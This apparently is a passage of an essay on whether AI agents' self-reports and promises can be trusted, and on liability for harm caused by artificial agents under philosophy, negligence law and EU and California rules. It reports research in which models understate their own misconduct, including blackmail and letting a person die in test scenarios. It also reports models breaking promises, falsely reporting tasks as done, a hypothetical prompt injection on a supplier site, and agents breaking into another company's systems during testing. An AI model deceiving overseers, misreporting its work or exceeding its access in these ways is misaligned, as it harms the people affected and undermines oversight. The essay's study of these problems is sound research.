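| The same items | Other models, each asked about itself | +0.35 |
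| Other models' measured behavior | No question asked | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about "you" did not. The generic question scored +0.28 and the question about "you" scored +0.24, a difference that could be chance. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behavior almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). The answers seem to reflect a rough general picture of how AI assistants behave, phrased in the first person.

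The +0.53 in the last row needs care, because it comes from measurements and a model could know itself quite well without matching it. Blandfort and Pawar used it mainly to estimate how much there was to know. If other models' behavior correlates with this model's at r, and the highest possible correlation is c, then the share of reliable variation that is specific to this model is

1 − (r/c)².

For instance, the share is about 0.56 when r = 0.6 and c = 0.9. It was only about 0.04 for knowledge questions, because models find the same subjects hard, so failing to find self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that models lack it.

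The share was about 0.97 in a test where a model works for an airline and customers press it to break the airline's rules, a job that resembles the purchasing agent's. Given the exact items, models scored +0.11 when asked about themselves and −0.09 when asked about agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves scored +0.24, so the difference between the first two scores may not reflect self-knowledge. Each of these correlations rests on only seven conditions.

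The long agentic tests have other weaknesses. A model sees only how an episode begins, so it may fail because forty steps are hard to foresee rather than because it lacks self-knowledge. Some of the leading models never misbehaved in certain tests, which left no variation to predict. The leading models may also have recognized that they were being tested, which the controls could not detect. Their direct self-reports were no better than the smaller models', but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement, and the leading models were run only at low reasoning effort.

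### A bias in the model's favor

Models predicted less misconduct from themselves than from AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, the gap was 15 percentage points when models had only a description of the evaluation and 9 points when they had the exact items. On the knowledge questions, they predicted higher scores for themselves, so they were not just giving themselves low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but they had predicted beforehand that models would understate their rates.

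In one set of scenarios, a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die to protect its goals. Models that had read the full scenario almost always predicted that they would do these things 0% of the time, but the actual rate of letting the person die was as high as 85% in some cases.

When Blandfort and Pawar used slang and added that models do this all the time, most models either kept denying it or gave admissions unrelated to what they did, so admissions may deserve no more trust than denials. The engineer would do better to ask how often a capable AI agent would split the order, which removes much of the bias without reducing accuracy. But nobody can hold the purchasing agent to that answer, because it is about agents in general.

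### Training changes the model it describes

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict how much more often they endorse a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". All four got better at this, but the training also changed how they answered. Afterward, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior, so they partly described how it used to behave. Llama's behavior changed most, but its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74). Perhaps the training had moved its behavior closer to its predictions, which would be welcome if the predicted behavior were good.

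They then repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama's accuracy in predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its reports of its general tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. This difference may explain some of the conflict among the studies. The computation that produces a response may already contain information about it, whereas a tendency, which is what the firm needs to know, shows only across many separate runs.

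### What "I would refuse" could mean

The answer could be a *forecast* of what the agent will do, an *intention* to do something, or a *commitment* to someone, who can then rely on it and complain if the agent breaks it. Suppose the bookkeeper says "I won't touch that account" and then steals from it. If she was making a forecast, it was false. If she was stating an intention, she abandoned it or was never sincere. If she was making her manager a promise, she also wronged him by breaking it.

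Read as a forecast, the purchasing agent's "I would refuse" is weak evidence and biased in the agent's favor. But the agent may be stating a policy instead. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "you" and about AI agents in general, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents. The answers about "you" tended to state a policy, while the others estimated a frequency. Moran pointed out that people, too, often state a policy when asked about themselves.

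The statement has a different problem if we read it as an intention. The bookkeeper's decision on Monday to leave the money alone can influence what she does on Friday. But if the run in which the agent answered the engineer leaves no memory, the agent's decision cannot influence the run that receives the order. The two runs share the same weights, but answering the engineer did not change them. The agent can at most have described a disposition it already had, and models are bad at describing their own dispositions.

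Models do not always do what they say they will, even within one conversation. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes repeated games in which Gemini proposed cooperating in the next round and did so, while Claude made the same proposal and then exploited a partner who cooperated. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often models follow through.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models departed from publicly announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios across six games, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had chosen the announcements for them, and there was no penalty for breaking one. Shi and colleagues expect that models would break their own promises too, but a person would also feel less bound by a promise that someone else had written for her.

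### Making the statement something to rely on

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment by who owes it, to whom, what action is owed, under what condition, within what time, and what would release the debtor. The paper calls a promise *empty* if nothing in the agent's setup could carry it out. For example, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty when it comes from a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it. If the agent can keep a promise, it still has to *anchor* it by using the right tool, for instance by scheduling the reminder.

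Models with no tools and no information about when they would run received 293 requests of this kind. Four small open models made an empty promise or falsely reported the task as done in 45.9% of their responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which mostly declined or asked questions instead. When the tools were available, every model sometimes promised to do the task without using them. Telling the small models how they ran cut their failures nearly in half when the task was impossible, but didn't help when a scheduler was available.

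An agent needs no scheduler to act on a statement like "I would refuse to split an order," but its later runs need access to the statement. The agent could write it into a memory that every run loads, along with the manager's name and the condition. The entry should also record who may cancel it. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models drop a promise when anyone directly tells them they are released, while smaller ones keep a promise even after the person they made it to has released them. A supplier in a hurry could then talk the purchasing agent out of a promise it had made to the manager. The agent can avoid this mistake by keeping a ledger of its promises and following the rule that only the person owed a promise can release it.

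The firm also needs a record of what the agent does. If it tested copies on 300 varied and realistic oversized requests and none split the order, it could be about 95% confident that the agent splits fewer than 1% of such orders. An agent that split 1% of them would split none of the 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record would apply only to that version of the agent, and the test requests must resemble real ones. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' behavior in scenarios invented by another model was a poor predictor of their behavior in the real tests (+0.14). An agent that could look up its own record could report it accurately in the first person without being able to introspect. Its answer would be a useful forecast about *this* agent, and the firm could check it.

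Accuracy alone would not make the answer a commitment. According to Fenoglio, a commitment requires the same standing among other people that accountability does. The firm could give the agent some of that standing by logging each broken promise, asking the agent to account for it, and requiring approval for every order until the agent has a clean record again. But unless these penalties matter to the agent, the firm is relying more on its own controls and on whoever is responsible for the agent than on the agent's promise.

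For split orders, payment software that adds up all the orders from one request would work better than any promise. A promise is more useful for conduct that software cannot easily check, such as whether the agent compares suppliers fairly. But such a promise is also harder to verify, so someone has to check a sample of the agent's decisions by hand.

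## Who is liable when an artificial agent's harm was or was not foreseeable

A firm that checks only a sample of the purchasing agent's decisions will miss some bad ones. Suppose the agent orders twenty cheap electric heaters for the office from an unfamiliar supplier. One catches fire and burns an employee's hand. The engineer, the firm and the company that sold the agent all tell her, truthfully, that they had no idea the agent would buy those heaters.

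### No one to blame, or only the maker

We usually divide responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its operator according to what the operator could expect it to do. If your candle burns down the house, that is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this scheme sometimes excuses everyone when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the elevator to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the elevator had since changed its own settings. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

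Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce the argument to two premises, which are the first two below. It also needs a third, about the machine:

1. People often cannot predict or control what a learning machine does.
2. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
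4. So, in these cases, no one is responsible.

Matthias contrasts the maker of a learning machine with a traditional programmer, who writes every instruction and can inspect the program at any time. He thinks this programmer is responsible for every error. This suggests the opposite worry, that a predictable machine is only a tool, and its maker alone is responsible for what it does. If so, the engineer turned the purchasing agent into a tool by running a copy of it.

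Both conclusions depend on the premise that the machine is not responsible. Without it, an unpredictable machine might be to blame for its own errors, and a predictable one might share the blame with its maker, as Ernie might with the goddess who designed him. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so the machine could be responsible even if its maker is fully responsible.

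A machine's predictability affects how much its maker is responsible for, but it is no reason to excuse the machine. Excusing it requires a different reason, such as the argument in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) that holding present machines responsible makes no sense because punishment and anger cannot affect them.

The premise about prediction is also weaker than it was in 2004, at least for agents whose weights stay fixed while they work. The engineer can run a copy of the purchasing agent on any request he can think of. He can't test requests that nobody has thought of, but he can estimate how often the agent will go wrong. Matthias dismisses such estimates in a footnote, writing that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but we don't normally need a guarantee, or a forecast of the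 particular accident, before we blame someone for taking a risk.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes this point with a case like Decina's, in which a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. Similarly, nobody can predict when or where a self-driving car will hit a cyclist, but anyone who uses one knows, or should know, that it could. An officer who gives a child soldier a gun is responsible for the civilians the child kills, although he can't predict whom the child will shoot.

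On this view, it is enough to foresee that an agent looking for low prices may buy unsafe goods, even if nobody foresaw that the purchasing agent would buy those heaters. In a similar example from Matthias, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Its maker may never have imagined the galloping, but could have imagined that a robot moving around an apartment might knock over a child.

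The reply has limits. As with Jeff, the cruel manager, the description of the outcome must not be too vague. The chapter also accepts that there may still be a gap when even the kind of harm was unforeseeable. And it names the user as the most obvious person to blame, which is less convincing for the purchasing agent, because the company that sold it probably knows far more than the firm about how such agents fail. Matthias himself grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning elevator without a proper warning about its dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, but it is a large concession, because a company that can't predict what its product will do at least knows that it can't, and can tell its customers.

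The chapter argues that a gap might not matter much. Technicians can often correct the system without blaming anyone, and a funeral can show respect for a victim even when there is no culprit. But neither would pay for the employee's treatment.

### Control gaps and too many people to ask

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is contradictory. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but we cannot blame any human being for it. If blame is fitting, we have a reason to blame someone, and we can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame can't be both fitting and impossible. This may rule out gaps as they define them, but Matthias's argument depends only on the weaker claim that no one is responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that this sometimes happens, and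 they call such cases accidents.

Their positive proposal is more useful. They say an agent has a *control gap* when it has less control over its actions than the moral control it should have or imitate, and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even before he hits anybody. For machines, designers, manufacturers and regulators, whom they call *enablers*, have the duty to close the gap. Enablers who neglect this duty may be indirectly to blame for what the machine does, much as someone who sabotages a car is to blame for the resulting crash.

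A control gap can often be closed without better prediction. The firm could stop the purchasing agent from buying any electrical product that lacks a safety certificate. It still couldn't predict which heaters the agent would choose, but it would have removed most of the danger. Matthias treats prediction and control as inseparable, but this example suggests that a firm can have control without prediction.

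Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible. He bases this on Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver must still answer to the child's parents, because he caused the death and had a duty to guard against such accidents. Calling it bad luck and walking away would be callous. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. It requires neither fault nor foresight, although the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care. Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made.

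If Kiener is right, the employee can demand an explanation from the engineer, the firm, the agent's seller and the maker of the heater, since even a small contribution to the harm is enough. That seems a reasonable demand. But even with four sincere explanations, she still wouldn't know who should pay, and Kiener admits that having so many answerable people creates practical difficulties.

Lang and colleagues believe that some responsibility gaps are real. In their main example, a radiologist suspects cancer but defers to an AI system that has a better record than his. The system is wrong and the patient dies. They suggest that doctors, hospitals and developers should voluntarily take on some responsibility in such cases, even though they are not strictly to blame. This could help patients whose hospitals are willing, but patients elsewhere would need a law.

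### Putting a number on blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to calculate how much foresight should count. They compare what someone did with each thing she could have done instead. Let δ be the amount by which her act raised the probability of the harm, compared with one alternative. (If the alternative would have been riskier, δ is 0.) Let c be the extra cost of the alternative, and let N be a number larger than the cost of any option. Her degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

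δ × (N − c) / N,

and her overall score is the highest that any alternative gives. A larger N makes cost matter less.

Suppose the company that makes the purchasing agent puts the probability of a serious injury at 5% if it releases the agent now and 1% if it tests it for three more months. Then δ is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If the testing would cost an extra $200,000 and N is $1 million, the score is

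0.04 × (1,000,000 − 200,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.032.

The company could also cancel the release, which would remove the risk, so δ would be 0.05. If canceling costs $800,000, it gives only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the overall score stays at 0.032. But if N is $10 million, testing gives 0.0392 and canceling gives 0.046. The choice of N therefore affects both how much we blame the company and what we blame it for not doing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this choice is partly subjective.

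The probabilities matter even more. Here are some other estimates, leaving out costs and the option of canceling:

| Whose estimates, or which case | Risk if released now | Risk after testing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 5% | 1% | 0.04 |
| A careless company that hasn't read its customers' complaints | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.001 |
| The same company, if it had read them | 20% | 1% | 0.19 |
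| A risk that everyone knows about but testing can't reduce | 20% | 20% | 0 |

If we used the careless company's own probability estimates, it could reduce its blame by not reading the complaints it received. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by allowing us to use the probabilities that a person *should* have had. They give the examples of a drinker who thinks he can drive safely and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings. By this standard, the careless company's blame score is 0.19. A score of 0.001 would be fairer if the complaints had never reached the company and no reasonable inquiry would have revealed the danger, because it would then not be at fault for its ignorance.

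The last row shows that the company is to blame for a harm only if it foresaw the harm and could have made it less likely. Here it could have made the harm less likely by canceling, which would give a score of 0.20 before costs.

The formula has some odd results. The value of δ doesn't depend on how bad the harm is, so before costs the company scores 0.04 whether the agent is likely to kill someone or to deliver the wrong paper. It also gives low scores when many people contribute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of a fishing fleet in which everyone overfishes, each of them expecting the others to do so anyway. Something similar could happen among the companies that supply the model, the agent and the heaters. Suppose at least two of the three must take precautions to prevent a fire, and each thinks that the others have only a 10% chance of doing so. One company's precautions will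 make a difference only if exactly one of the others also takes them. The probability of that is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Each company therefore scores 0.18 before costs, but as a group they would score 1 because together they could certainly have prevented the fire. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members.

### Negligence and the acts of others

Courts ask similar questions in negligence cases, though they don't calculate such scores. The employee would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen that kind of harm. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp that workmen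 had left by an open manhole in Edinburgh exploded and badly burned a boy. The boy won because a child could be expected to burn himself on the lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

This standard becomes more demanding as prediction gets cheaper. If an engineer can run a copy of the agent overnight for a few dollars, reasonable care may well require doing so and reading the log.

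A defendant may also argue that somebody else's free act broke the chain of causation. If you leave a ladder in your garden and a stranger uses it to smash a window down the street, a court will usually hold only the stranger responsible. But the act may not break the chain if the defendant should have guarded against it. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), guards at an island camp slept while young offenders escaped and damaged a yacht. The offenders had acted freely, but Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable, because the guards were there to prevent such escapes.

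The client could use the same argument against the bookkeeper's firm. The bookkeeper chose to steal, but a second signature is meant to prevent such theft. The client's case would be even stronger if the auditor had shown his note to the manager.

A dishonest supplier might hide text on its website that instructs artificial purchasing agents to ignore safety certificates. That would be a deliberate act by a third party, but it may not break the chain of causation, because developers know about such tricks. If a purchasing agent meets List's conditions and has free will, its maker might also argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain. But if a free human choice doesn't protect a defendant who should have guarded against it, a free choice by software shouldn't either.

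### Paying without having predicted

Strict liability makes foresight less important because the injured employee doesn't have to prove carelessness. A company that must pay for injuries can plan for them without knowing when they will happen. If one order in 100,000 leads to an injury and the average injury costs $50,000, the company can add 50 cents to the price of each order or buy insurance. Matthias was right that statistics can't establish who is to blame for a particular error, but the company can cover the cost without knowing that.

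Vicarious liability doesn't require an employer to have predicted what its employee did. But it doesn't apply neatly to software, because it holds the employer liable for a wrong the employee committed, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of committing a wrong. A court can avoid this problem by treating the software's actions as the company's own.

A Canadian tribunal did roughly this in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary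 page. The reasoning the committee quotes does not depend on whether Air Canada could have foreseen the chatbot's mistake, so it offers little guidance on foreseeability.

### The European rules

The main new European law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage caused by defective products, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. (The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from December 9.) The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court must presume a defect or causal link that she has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the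 presumption.

Several of its rules bear on the arguments about prediction:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to go on learning after its release.
- A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the release. It can't do so if the defect comes from software or updates that it still controls.
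- It can also escape by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow the defect to be discovered. Its own ignorance is not enough.
- Its liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

Matthias's elevator manufacturer could therefore no longer avoid liability merely by showing that the elevator had learned something new. The purchasing agent's seller could not reduce what it owes the employee by pointing to the heater's maker, although the employee would first have to show that the agent itself was defective. The defense for undiscoverable defects still allows something like a responsibility gap, but it will be hard to use for an agent that anyone with a copy could have tested.

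The Directive's biggest limit is the kind of harm it covers. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work at all. The executive on the 34th floor would get nothing for his missed meeting, nor would the firm for a bad $18,000 order. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. They would have to rely on contracts or other national laws.

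The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the center-right replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and doesn't specify when victims can claim compensation.

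Who is liable when an agent causes harm during testing remains unsettled. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes this question as part of the renewed debate. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed its product on the market nor put it into service, so it may not cover harm caused by an agent that escapes from a test. This exemption is awkward because developers test agents when they know least about what the agents will do.

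### California and the defense of autonomy

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have harmed someone may not argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

Under the law, the employee would still have to prove her case, and defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence. The seller of the purchasing agent can't argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm. If the claim is for negligence and the court agrees, the seller may not have to pay. The law leaves Matthias's point about prediction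 for courts to decide case by case. As of June 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defense, and it described the bill as a precaution.

### Suing the agent

None of these rules makes the artificial agent liable. The European Directive imposes liability on manufacturers, importers and other businesses, and defines a manufacturer as a "natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organization such as a company. California's law concerns the people and companies behind the AI. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to have its chatbot treated as a separate legal entity.

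A legislature could make agents legal persons, as it has with companies. But the employee would gain nothing from suing the purchasing agent unless someone had given it money or insurance. The committee quotes a warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that personhood for AI could let the companies that profit from it avoid paying for the harm it does. That would happen only if the agent's liability replaced theirs. The law already holds careless guards liable for harm done by prisoners who act freely, so it could make an agent pay from its own funds and still hold the company liable if it should have foreseen what the agent would do.
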